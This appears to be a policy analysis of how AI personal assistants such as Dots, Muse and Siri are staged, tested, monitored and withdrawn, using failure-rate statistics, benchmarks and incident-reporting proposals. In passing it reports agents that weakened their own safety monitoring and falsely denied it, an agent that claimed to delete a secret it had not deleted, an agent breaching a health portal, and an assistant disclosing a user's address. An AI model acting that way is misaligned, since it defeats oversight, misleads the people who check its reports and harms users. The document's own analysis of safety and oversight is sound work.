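More users and more powers add risk in different ways. Going from 100,000 users to a million multiplies the existing failures by about ten and reveals some that were too rare to notice. Letting the assistant pay bills adds failures that could not have appeared when people used it only to read email, no matter how many did. Developers should therefore start with a small group again when they add a new power.

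### Why small tests miss rare failures

Suppose 10 million people each have an assistant that takes five consequential actions a day, such as sending a message or making a payment. If one in 100,000 of those 50 million daily actions goes seriously wrong, there are 500 serious failures a day. Now suppose 200 employees had tested the assistant for a month beforehand at the same rate of use. They would have covered 30,000 actions, with a 74% chance of seeing no serious failure.

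To see how long a test would have to be, let $p$ be the failure rate and $n$ the number of independent trials. The chance of getting through all of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Ruling out a rate of $p$ or higher with 95% confidence means that this chance must be 5% or less:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of one in 100,000, it requires about 300,000 trials without a failure. The 200 employees would need ten months to take that many actions, while the 10 million users would need less than nine minutes.

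A good assistant can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in 300,000, a third of the maximum allowed, it still has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 300,000 trials. After one failure, the company needs about 474,000 trials in total to support the same conclusion.

Published safety scores are far too coarse to distinguish between very low failure rates. In its 2025 report on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave a score of 0.932 for avoiding unsafe answers about personal data. The test used a chosen set of requests, so the score doesn't mean that 7% of everyday answers were unsafe. Even a perfect score of 1.000, rounded to three decimals, would be the same whether the assistant failed once in 10,000 answers or once in 100,000.

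Real use also breaks the assumptions behind the rule of three. One is that the trials are independent. A tester's actions tend to resemble each other, because the same person asks for similar things in the same accounts. If each tester takes $m$ actions, and $\rho$ measures how alike one tester's results are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the test is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

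independent trials. With 1,000 testers, 300 actions each and $\rho = 0.01$, the 300,000 actions are worth about 75,000. They rule out only rates above one in 25,000, which would still allow 2,000 failures a day among 10 million users.

The testers may also differ from the public. Suppose one user in 200 shares a mailbox with someone else, and the assistant confuses the two owners once in 1,000 actions. If it takes five actions a day for each of these users, there will be 250 failures a day among 10 million users. A test group of 1,000 typical users would include about five people who share a mailbox and see one failure every 40 days on average. A group of software engineers might not include anyone who shares a mailbox.

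The calculation also works only if testers notice every failure and the assistant stays the same. If they notice only one failure in five, they need 1.5 million trials instead of 300,000. When a developer changes the model, some of the earlier evidence no longer applies. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems". The calculation doesn't apply to attackers, because someone who finds a message that works will keep sending it.

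Small tests are still worthwhile because they find common failures quickly. If something goes wrong once in 100 actions, 300 trials have a 95% chance of revealing it. But small tests can't support a claim that an assistant is safe for 10 million people.

### How Dots, Muse and Siri reached the public

OpenAI, Meta and Apple have each released their assistants in parts, but in different orders and for different reasons.

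| | Dots | Muse | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Subscribers to more expensive plans, 29 September 2026 | Adults in the United States, 8 September | The new Siri AI in eight of Apple's own apps, 23 November |
| Next steps | Some Plus subscribers in November, then all of them, and Europe, on 2 December | Britain on 24 November | Longer tasks in Apple's apps, expected in December, then other companies' apps in 2027 |
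| What the company held back | Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet outside the United States | Bank data in Britain | An autonomous agent, reportedly until late 2027 at the earliest |
| Reason | Computing costs, learning from early users, and approvals in Europe | Talks with regulators and any licences it needs | Reports mention a slow release cycle but quote no reason from Apple |

Dots started with people who pay at least $100 a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that the product needs a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use it. Both reasons are sensible, but price is a poor way to choose a test group. Forlini quotes OpenAI describing these subscribers as power users and "eager early adopters". They probably check their settings more often than the average user and forgive more mistakes,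 so a low complaint rate among them is weak evidence that other users would complain as rarely.

A trial with ordinary subscribers would help to fill that gap, and OpenAI held one. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some Plus subscribers tested Dots in November. *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) covered the test on 20 November, 12 days before OpenAI opened Dots to all Plus subscribers. OpenAI told reporters that work with Pro users had made Dots more reliable and that its models had become more efficient. Forlini's account gives a figure for efficiency, that GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, but no failure rate to support the claim about reliability.

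OpenAI also changed several things on 2 December. It added users and countries, let dots sign in to websites with saved passwords, and gave American Plus subscribers a way to approve purchases. It had begun running some tasks on different models the month before. If complaints rise in January, OpenAI will have to work out which change caused the increase. It can compare groups, such as Plus subscribers in Britain and the United States, but introducing the changes some weeks apart would have given a clearer answer. One addition, an activity view, helps users limit harm by letting them watch, stop or redirect a dot's background work.

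OpenAI was more careful in its choice of model. The day before it announced Dots, it held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. TechSpot reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, described this model as more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorised actions. Such persistence is especially risky in an assistant with access to a mailbox. OpenAI instead launched Dots on GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier in September, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

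An older model isn't necessarily harmless. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave Astra its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards for Astra's release.

Ortiz attributes OpenAI's European delay to the extra time that regulatory approvals took, but doesn't say which approvals. Neither the EU nor the UK requires a general licence for an assistant, so OpenAI may have meant talks with regulators rather than formal permission.

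Meta's first public step was much larger. It offered Muse free to adults across the United States, reportedly before adding confidential computing, the privacy protection described in the section on personal data. Meta released Muse in Britain 11 weeks later without access to bank data, which may require a licence there. Faisal reports that the British version can't access investments or mortgage details either.

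Holding back a risky feature while offering the rest is a good way to enter a new country. But Americans could already give Muse their bank data when it launched in Britain, so Meta seems to have been cautious there because of the law rather than evidence about how often Muse makes mistakes with money.

Apple is the slowest of the three. Its new Siri can act inside Calendar, Mail, Messages and five other Apple apps. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reports that the autonomous version won't arrive before late 2027 (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *Apple Rolls Out Siri AI Across Eight Apps*). He had earlier cautioned that Apple might drop its plans for a Siri agent (cited in Rechsteiner, 2026, *Siri soll 2027 zum Agenten werden*).

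The reports suggest that Apple is waiting for reasons other than caution. Apple fixes its plans for new features nearly a year ahead, which Faisal gives as one reason it has fallen behind. Chawake (2026) reports in *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast* that its chief executive, John Ternus, is pressing engineers to speed up. Employees have yet to notice much difference, according to Charlton (2026) in *Gurman*. Still, whether or not this was the reason, starting with its own apps gives Apple a chance to find mistakes where it controls both the assistant and the software the assistant acts on.

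### A benchmark for always-on assistants

Before any of these steps, companies can learn a good deal by testing an assistant in a simulated life. *Claw-Anything* (2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for assistants with broad access to a person's accounts and devices. A language model invents a person and adds more than three months of events to that person's email, calendar and other services. Some events matter to the later task, while others are irrelevant or contradict each other. The assistant then gets one of 200 tasks, which people have checked. On average, a task involves about ten services and 192,000 words of records.

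GPT-5.5, the best of the models tested, completed 34.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. Given three attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 53.5% and all three times on 20%. If every task had the same 34.5% chance of success and attempts were independent, those figures would have been 72% and 4%. GPT-5.5 must therefore be much more reliable on some tasks than on others, so thousands of successful calendar entries are poor evidence that an assistant can handle refunds. A company could use this variation to decide which tasks to release first.

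Tasks that called for initiative, in which the assistant checks the user's accounts from time to time and has to recommend something useful without being asked, were especially hard. In a comparison, the success rate was 6.7% for these tasks and 25.9% for ordinary requests. This is worrying for products like Muse and Dots, which are advertised as able to help before the user asks.

Access both helped and hindered the models. Without the record of past events, their success rate on tasks that depended on it fell from 21% to zero. But they did worse as the record got longer or a task involved more services. The most common failure was finding the relevant information but not acting on it correctly.

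GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-6 Astra, so today's assistants may well do better. Results may also improve quickly with training. In *Claw-Anything*, training a small open model on 1,500 successful runs from similar simulated tasks raised its score from 9.8% to 33.5%, almost level with GPT-5.5.

A score of 34.5% doesn't show how often the assistant caused harm, because doing nothing and emailing a medical report to the wrong person both count as failures. A more serious problem is that an assistant may lose few points for reading or sending something it shouldn't have if it still reaches the right result. Many tasks have several good solutions, so the scoring gives more weight to the final result than to the steps along the way. The analysis of failures also lists asking too many questions, which might be the right thing to do before a risky action.

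The benchmark's distractions are stray events and conflicting facts, not messages from attackers, and its invented people can't be upset or lose money. A release decision therefore needs a second kind of test, such as the paired traps and controls that Olieslagers and colleagues built to measure restraint.

### Norms for deciding on a release

If tests can't establish a very low failure rate, a company needs some other basis for going ahead, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day before Dots, calls them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as in those industries is difficult. The paper is about training models, but the same method could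 suit the launch of an assistant.

In a safety case for home addresses, the company might claim that the assistant never reveals one without the user's approval. It would then have to show that every outgoing message passes through a check, that the check recognises addresses in different formats, and that the approval prompt shows who will receive the address. An outsider could challenge each of these claims separately. The argument is strongest when it relies on what the software makes impossible. If the assistant has no access to the address, the company doesn't need 300,000 trials to show that the assistant won't reveal it. The weakness of a safety case is that the company writing it wants to launch, so someone else should look for its faults.

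Outside testing can provide that person. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They will have much better access than outsiders usually get, but an assistant's users need more than alignment and monitoring tested. Before launch, a company could also give independent testers accounts with invented mailboxes and small sums of money. This would cost little and would have let Wajo's researchers include Muse and Dots in their comparison.

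Cautious defaults protect the many users who never open the settings. OpenAI has some good ones. When a dot does background research that nobody asked for, it is limited to read-only tools, so it can't send a message or change anything in a connected app. Purchases need approval, and users change passwords themselves.

Limiting an assistant's access makes it less useful. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, Altman advised users to give agents "the minimum access required to complete a task", as EM360Tech reported. But many of the tasks in *Claw-Anything* are impossible without broad access. A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant read a new account when a task requires it, and to grant each power to change something separately.

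The best-supported norm is to release reversible actions first, because the rule of three gives a direct reason for it. Suppose a company will accept an average harm of $h$ per action, and one mistake does harm $H$. The failure rate can then be at most $h/H$, so the company needs about

$$n \approx \frac{3H}{h}$$

trials without a failure. With $h$ at a tenth of a cent, or about $1.80 a year for someone whose assistant takes five actions a day, the requirement grows quickly:

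| Action | Harm from one mistake | Highest acceptable rate | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label an email | $1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Buy something the user can return | $20 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Book a non-refundable hotel | $900 | 1 in 900,000 | 2,700,000 |

A few hundred employees can properly test email labelling in a week, but not non-refundable hotel bookings, so the assistant should get that ability later or keep asking for approval before it books. A company can also make some actions easier to reverse by holding outgoing email for a few minutes, moving deleted files to a folder, or choosing refundable fares by default. Disclosure is the main exception, because software can't undo it once someone has read private information such as a home address.

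The evidence for starting with adults is weaker, but the practice is reasonable because adults can more easily judge what they are agreeing to, and most have a bank account and legal rights of their own. Meta followed this norm with Muse. But a release to adults gives no evidence about how teenagers would use the assistant, so a company that later admits teenagers should treat them as a new limited group. Some teenagers will also get in earlier by giving a false age, and the records won't identify them as minors.

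### The costs of waiting

These steps take time, and people who could benefit have to wait. Someone whose disability makes online forms difficult may lose far more from a delay than someone who wants help with a restaurant booking. A company can also learn only so much without real users. In 2025, Altman said that OpenAI needed a chance to study and improve ChatGPT agent "in the wild". The failure-rate calculation supports him on the need for real users, but it also supports releasing an assistant to thousands of people before millions.

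A limited stage needn't last long. At five actions a day each, 100,000 users would complete 300,000 actions in less than a day. The remaining time gives users a chance to notice failures, since they may not discover a wrong payment until their monthly card statement arrives. Four or five weeks would be enough to reveal many such problems, though not gradual ones like emotional reliance.

A company can weigh a limited release against the benefits it delays, much as the previous section weighed a regulator's review. Suppose again that an assistant is worth about $2 a week to each user. If 10 million people wait four weeks while 100,000 others try it, the delay costs those waiting $80 million. Suppose also that the assistant may have a flaw that would cost the average user $10 a week and take four weeks to find and fix. The flaw would cost users $400 million in a full release, but only $4 million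 in the limited one. The wait is worthwhile if the chance of such a flaw is above about 20%.

A company weighs these costs differently, however. It bears only part of the harm, and it loses more than a few weeks of income if a competitor releases first, because users who have connected their accounts and taught an assistant their preferences are unlikely to start again with another. The need for money adds to the pressure to release. Forlini cites reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and is struggling to raise another $20 billion. Apple also wants an agent to match Dots, Muse and Grok, according to Gizchina's *Apple Plans Agent Siri for 2027, China Waits* (2026).

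OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes wait despite this pressure. But OpenAI gave up relatively little by waiting, because it could still launch Dots on the model it already had. A company with no older model to fall back on would find it harder to wait. Norms that slow every competitor equally, such as a common notice period before launch, are therefore more likely to last than one company's promise to wait.

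### Why open-source assistants escape staging

A staged release requires someone to control who can use what, and nobody has that control over OpenClaw. Anyone can download its code from GitHub, a public site for sharing software. The project can call a version experimental, but it can't limit that version to 1,000 users or to adults in one country. It also can't withhold a capability, because a user can add a missing connector or remove an approval prompt by editing the code.

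The project also lacks the evidence it needs to decide when to widen access. A company can count its assistant's actions, but volunteers who collect no data from users see only the problems people choose to report. Ten reports of deleted email could come from 1,000 installations or from a million. Each installation may also use a different model and different instructions, so even a complete count would combine many different assistants.

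A mail provider can still restrict how many messages an agent sends, and a company that rents out the model can refuse certain tasks. Neither limit covers everything, and the second doesn't apply when someone runs a downloaded model at home. The project itself has the most influence through the defaults it sets. If a new installation can read and draft but not send or delete, most users will begin with the safer actions, and those who want more will have to enable it deliberately.

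Open code also lets other people build safer versions. NanoClaw, an alternative listed in *Claw-Anything*, runs the agent in containers (sealed-off workspaces) for security. Outsiders can also test open software without asking permission, as Shapira's team and Wajo did with OpenClaw.

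## Monitoring, reporting incidents and withdrawing features

Even a careful staged release will miss failures that appear only among millions of users, so a company also needs a plan for responding to them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides the response to a critical safety incident into detection and triage, investigation and mitigation, and external reporting. The framework covers dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so it wouldn't apply to a wrong hotel booking, but a fault in a personal assistant calls for similar steps.

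| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Detect the failure | The user doesn't notice, or the person harmed doesn't know that software was involved |
| Preserve the record | The log expires, or leaves out the permission the assistant relied on |
| Warn the people affected | The company can't identify them, or the warning looks like a scam |
| Tell the authorities | No reporting law covers the harm, or the company decides that the event wasn't a breach |
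| Limit or withdraw the feature | Tasks stop halfway, or the data has already left |
| Publish what happened | The account omits the details that other companies need to avoid the same fault |

Complaints are often the first sign of a fault. If a share $s$ of the people harmed complain, and support staff investigate after $k$ similar complaints, then on average $k/s$ people are harmed before the investigation starts. If one person in 50 complains and staff wait for five complaints, that is 250 people. The failure rate doesn't change this number, because a rarer fault takes longer to harm 250 people. If a "this went wrong" button persuaded one person in ten to complain, the number would fall to 50.

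Such a button wouldn't help third parties. The buyer in Toronto left Matt Robb a bad review, but Meta learned nothing about Muse from it. A label on automated messages could include a link for reporting a problem.

After an attack, the company shouldn't rely on the assistant to warn users, because the attacker may still control it. The warning should also specify which email went to whom, because people told only that "some users may be affected" may not realize they need to act, for example by calling their bank.

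### What a log has to contain

Investigators tracing a harm need to know what the assistant did and why the software allowed it. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary logs are too coarse for this because engineers design them to find faults in single components. Provenance here means a record that links an outcome to the components, people and companies that contributed to it. Developers have to build in this record-keeping before release, because nobody can recover information that the software never stored.

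For the keyboard sale, a useful record would contain at least the following:

| Record | In the keyboard sale | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Robb's request, in his own words | Whether he set a minimum price |
| Data read | The buyer's messages and the reply template | Where the address came from |
| Action | The text, recipient and time of each message | What the buyer relied on |
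| Permission relied on | "Allow Always", and the screen on which Robb chose it | Whether he could have known what it covered |
| Versions | The model, software and company instructions in use | Whether Meta can reproduce the failure |

The entry for permission is easy to get wrong. A log that records only "permission: yes" would support Meta's finding that Muse followed its settings, but it wouldn't show what Robb thought he was agreeing to.

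Ordinary software should write the log, because an agent's own account isn't reliable. Ash, for example, claimed to have deleted a secret that was still in the mailbox. The company could also store a short digital fingerprint of the log on the user's phone after each task. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the log's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone later altered an entry.

Hu and colleagues also propose a way to turn such records into shares of responsibility. Let $\tau$ be the recorded course of events and $\tau_{-p}$ the same events without the relevant decisions of party $p$. That party's causal contribution is

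$$\kappa_p = P(\text{harm} \mid \tau) - P(\text{harm} \mid \tau_{-p}).$$

Each party that could reasonably have foreseen the harm has a share proportional to $\kappa_p$. Any remainder goes to institutions, such as certifiers, that could have closed the gap but didn't.

Suppose the chance of an unwanted visit was 30% as things stood, 1% if Meta had kept addresses out of reply templates, and 2% if Robb had not chosen "Allow Always". Subtracting each of the lower figures from 30% gives contributions of 0.29 for Meta and 0.28 for Robb, so they would share the responsibility almost equally. But if Robb couldn't reasonably have foreseen that the setting covered his address, his share would fall to zero. Because the result depends much more on that judgement than on the probabilities, there is good reason to keep a copy of the permission screen.

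The formula fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If two add-ons both send the address to the same buyer, removing either one leaves the visit just as likely. Then $\kappa$ is zero for both, and their makers escape responsibility even if both were careless.

Investigators can estimate $\kappa$ by running the task again with one component changed. A language model's output varies, so they might need a few dozen runs of each version to tell 30% from 1%. They would also need the original model, which the company may have replaced by then.

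Provenance could also help stop a failure in progress. Hu and colleagues trained monitors to predict from an agent's first steps whether a run would fail. On four sets of test tasks, the monitors did better than chance and a language model without special training. In web tasks, an early return to the homepage carried an 86% risk of failure, compared with 4% for a search specific to the task. But a monitor that predicts failed tasks won't necessarily detect harmful ones. Muse, for example, was making good progress towards a sale when it gave out the address. One of the monitors also rated entering a username as low-risk, although a personal assistant's authority matters a great deal when it signs in.

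The main objection to these measures is that they cost money and favour large firms. Hu and colleagues reply that a lack of trust holds agents back more than the cost of records does. Their evidence comes from business surveys and self-driving cars, and it applies poorly to consumers, millions of whom downloaded Muse without such records. A better reply is that the records in the table already pass through the agent software, so they cost little to store. Hu and colleagues also want developers to test every combination of components that might run together, which is much harder. An assistant with 30 add-ons has 435 possible pairs and more than a billion possible combinations.

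### Monitoring without reading everyone's mail

A log detailed enough to show how an assistant disclosed a user's cancer appointment may itself contain the appointment. The company can reduce this risk by recording which email the assistant read and a fingerprint of its text, while leaving the email in the user's mailbox. But if the user deletes the email, the company can no longer use the log to find out what the email said.

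Deciding how long to keep a log is also hard. Someone who asks an assistant in March to book a hotel for August may not discover a mistake until August, when a log that expires after 30 days would be gone. One compromise is to delete the text after a few weeks but keep the list of actions and permissions for a year or more.

Live monitoring intrudes further on users' privacy. In the previous section's example, 10 million assistants took 50 million actions a day, of which 500 went seriously wrong. A monitor that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged one harmless action in 1,000 would raise 450 correct alerts and about 50,000 false ones a day. Staff who opened every alert would be reading private material, and more than 99% of the alerts would show nothing wrong.

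OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* allows the company to monitor any content on its platforms to prevent misuse. Some business customers get stronger protection. Under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. The drawback is that its safety systems have then had to judge each interaction separately, while some misuse shows only across many. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a system called Private Safety Processing to address this. OpenAI describes it as working roughly like this:

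1. The customer's content stays on computers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form, with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems examine related interactions together, looking for patterns such as repeated attempts to get around a safeguard, or an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop.
3. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity, and the customer receives the full alert.
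4. OpenAI decides whether to act. Its staff can't see the content unless the customer chooses to share it, for example to appeal.

The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for human review because US law requires it to report them.

OpenAI's announcement leaves the hardest technical question to a later paper. Software has to read the text to judge it, so the protection depends on where the software decrypts the text and who can change that software. Confidential computing, which keeps a machine's operator out of a running program, is one possible answer. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads its work on private infrastructure, presents it as a way to give stronger guarantees than company policy can, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties.

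Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, keeps data for 30 days from business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says the companies differ in who holds the evidence. Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI holds the alert and leaves the case with the customer. Gogia adds that a system can't detect behaviour over time without storing some information, and that OpenAI's system is not a forensic record.

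Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. In a version for personal assistants, the user's phone could hold the keys, and the company would learn only that an assistant had disclosed an address without specific approval. That would be enough for the company to count failures and notice a sudden increase.

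But the design suits a bank better than a household. A bank has security staff who can investigate an alert, while most people at home would dismiss it. The design also leaves the evidence with the customer, who may be the one misusing the assistant. Someone who uses an assistant to harass a former partner, for example, controls the record of it. A court could order them to produce the record, but they may already have deleted it.

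### The ICO's voluntary schemes

Regulators need information from the company too. When Muse launched in Britain, Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the data protection regulator, the ICO. The ICO says the scheme is meant to let it scrutinise "the technology, the user experience and feedback" as the product develops. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* reports that the regulator announced a similar agreement with OpenAI for Dots on 2 December, in almost the same words, and calls the scheme "lighter than it sounds".

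Very little about Meta's scheme is public beyond its purpose. The ICO's statement doesn't specify what Meta has to report, how often or for how long. It also doesn't mention any penalty for leaving or any commitment to publish results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the scheme would cover something like the Signal messages, which Meta's staff reported in internal posts.

The scheme is still worth having. The ICO may learn about a problem weeks before anyone makes a formal complaint, and it keeps its legal powers to demand information and impose fines. A company may also speak more freely if it doesn't expect every report to appear in the press. That is a reason to keep individual reports confidential, but it doesn't apply to the scheme's terms. A one-page list from the ICO of what Meta and OpenAI must report and by when would expose no secrets and would let people judge whether the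 companies had complied.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its own agents

The best evidence on how a company discloses failures comes from incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Those agents were not consumer assistants such as Dots, so the incidents show how the company handles failures but not how often a dot misbehaves.

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Few companies publish so many of their own failures, so OpenAI deserves some credit. But California's complaint alleges more than 80 losses of control in testing. The two counts may use different definitions, and without a shared definition it is hard to judge from a company's total whether its agents are becoming safer.

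One of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The dates don't show whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach, which better monitoring would address, or slow to report it, which a legal deadline would address. Either way, the portal's operator lost up to three months in which it could have checked its records and fixed the flaw.

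OpenAI's monitoring has also failed. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). Monitoring should therefore run where the agent cannot change it.

Disclosure of the Hugging Face attack was accompanied by action. Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* reports that by 18 August OpenAI had temporarily paused training on some of its latest models while it secured its research systems and expanded monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Anthropic and Meta have also revealed that models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls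 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### Ways to withdraw a feature

Pausing a training run inconveniences mainly the company, but withdrawing part of an assistant affects people who rely on it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, an early framework for responding to incidents with AI models, set out a range of corrections to make after release, up to emergency shutdown. For a personal assistant, the main ones are these:

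| Method | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off one feature | That feature, for all users | Other routes to the same harm |
| Revoke a connector's access | New reading and acting through that connector | Copies already made, and any browser session still signed in |
| Return to an earlier model | Faults that the new model introduced | The old model's faults, and false entries in memory |
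| Shut down the assistant | Everything it does on the company's computers | Unfinished tasks, and the harm already done |

Switching off one feature is usually the best first step because it disrupts users least. Meta did this when it paused chat sharing. This works only if the company built the feature to be turned off separately.

Revoking a dot's access to an account, such as one with an airline, may leave the dot logged in through its browser. A single "disconnect" button should end both the connection and the browser session.

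Restoring an earlier model is sensible when an update caused the fault, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o. But the company may have replaced that earlier model because attackers had learned to fool it. The newer model may also have saved wrong guesses about the user to memory, and the earlier model will then read them as facts.

Stopping an assistant suddenly can also cause harm. If the company shuts it down after it has cancelled a passenger's old flight but before it has booked the new one, the passenger has no flight. The software should therefore start no new tasks, finish or reverse the steps already under way where that is safe, and send the user a list of what remains. If an attacker is emptying accounts, the software should stop everything immediately and send the list afterwards.

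No company can do any of this for OpenClaw. Its developers can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and mail providers and model companies can restrict only some installations. OpenAI runs agents of this type internally with isolated workspaces, separate agent identities, automatic review and monitoring tools. A home user would have to set up all of that alone.

A central off switch for open-source agents would be dangerous, since whoever controlled or stole it could disable thousands of assistants. A public list of unsafe versions and add-ons would carry less risk. Agents could check the list each day and refuse to run any listed version or add-on unless the owner overrode the warning.

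### Compulsory incident reports

Existing reporting laws cover only some of these failures. In the UK and the EU, a company that discovers a breach of personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. But the law defines a breach as a failure of security, so a company that concludes its controls worked as intended, as Meta did about the keyboard sale, may decide it does not have to report the incident.

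Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act requires incident reports for high-risk systems, a category that excludes most of what personal assistants do. An assistant could make 2,000 wrong hotel bookings without triggering a reporting duty under either law.

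If a wider reporting duty covered every mistake, regulators would get thousands of reports about minor ones, such as wrong calendar entries, and might overlook the serious ones. The duty would also cover only the problems a company knows about, so it would reward companies that don't look for them. Public reports of an unfixed flaw would help attackers.

These difficulties affect how a reporting duty should be designed more than whether there should be one. Companies could report severe or irreversible harm within days and send monthly totals for all other incidents, along with the number of actions their assistants took. Regulators need the number of actions because 100 wrong payments out of 10,000 is a much higher error rate than 100 out of 10 million. Regulators could delay publishing a report until the company had fixed the flaw. To encourage companies to look for incidents, lawmakers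 could borrow from American aviation, where NASA has collected confidential reports since 1976 and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. That protection should cover fines but not compensation, because the person who lost £900 still needs the money.

### Assessors inside companies

A regulator that receives a report still has to trust the company's account, but assessors who work inside the company can check it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and hopes to do so from inside companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the incident's timing supports it.

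OpenAI gave its first four assessors different terms in November. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Under Apollo's conditions, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

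Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff, and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

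The lack of access to internal messages is a serious weakness. Much of what the public knows about Muse's unwanted actions comes from Meta employees' internal posts, which Reuters obtained. An assessor who saw only test results and documents selected by Meta might have missed all of those actions.

OpenAI's first assessments also concern training and internal use, so none of them will show how a dot behaves in someone's mailbox. Outside experts can help assess that behaviour. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped OpenAI find and fix security flaws in ChatGPT agent. An assessor for Dots would need access to complaints and to a sample of logs from users who agreed to share them, and the right to trace a reported failure from the first message to the fix.

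Assessors who depend on a company for access may also soften their findings to keep it. A regulator could reduce that pressure by choosing the assessors and charging the company for their work.

### Public incident databases

Public databases can record incidents without a company's permission. The two that Wang and colleagues used held 3,754 records between them in June 2026. Journalists, researchers and competitors can learn from these records, including about small firms that no regulator is watching.

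Their coverage is patchy, however. Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents from one database with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six in both. If the two databases picked incidents independently, the total number of such incidents would be about

$$\frac{20 \times 16}{6} \approx 53.$$

Together they listed 30, so about 23 would be in neither. The true number is probably higher, because both databases rely on press coverage and so tend to include the same prominent cases.

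The entries also leave out much of what an investigator would want to know. Wang and colleagues found that reports rarely document an agent's approval requirements, whether it was running in the background, or what actions it could take, so they had to sort incidents into just two levels of autonomy. An entry may record that an assistant sent an email its user didn't want, for example, but not whether the user had given it standing permission to send email.

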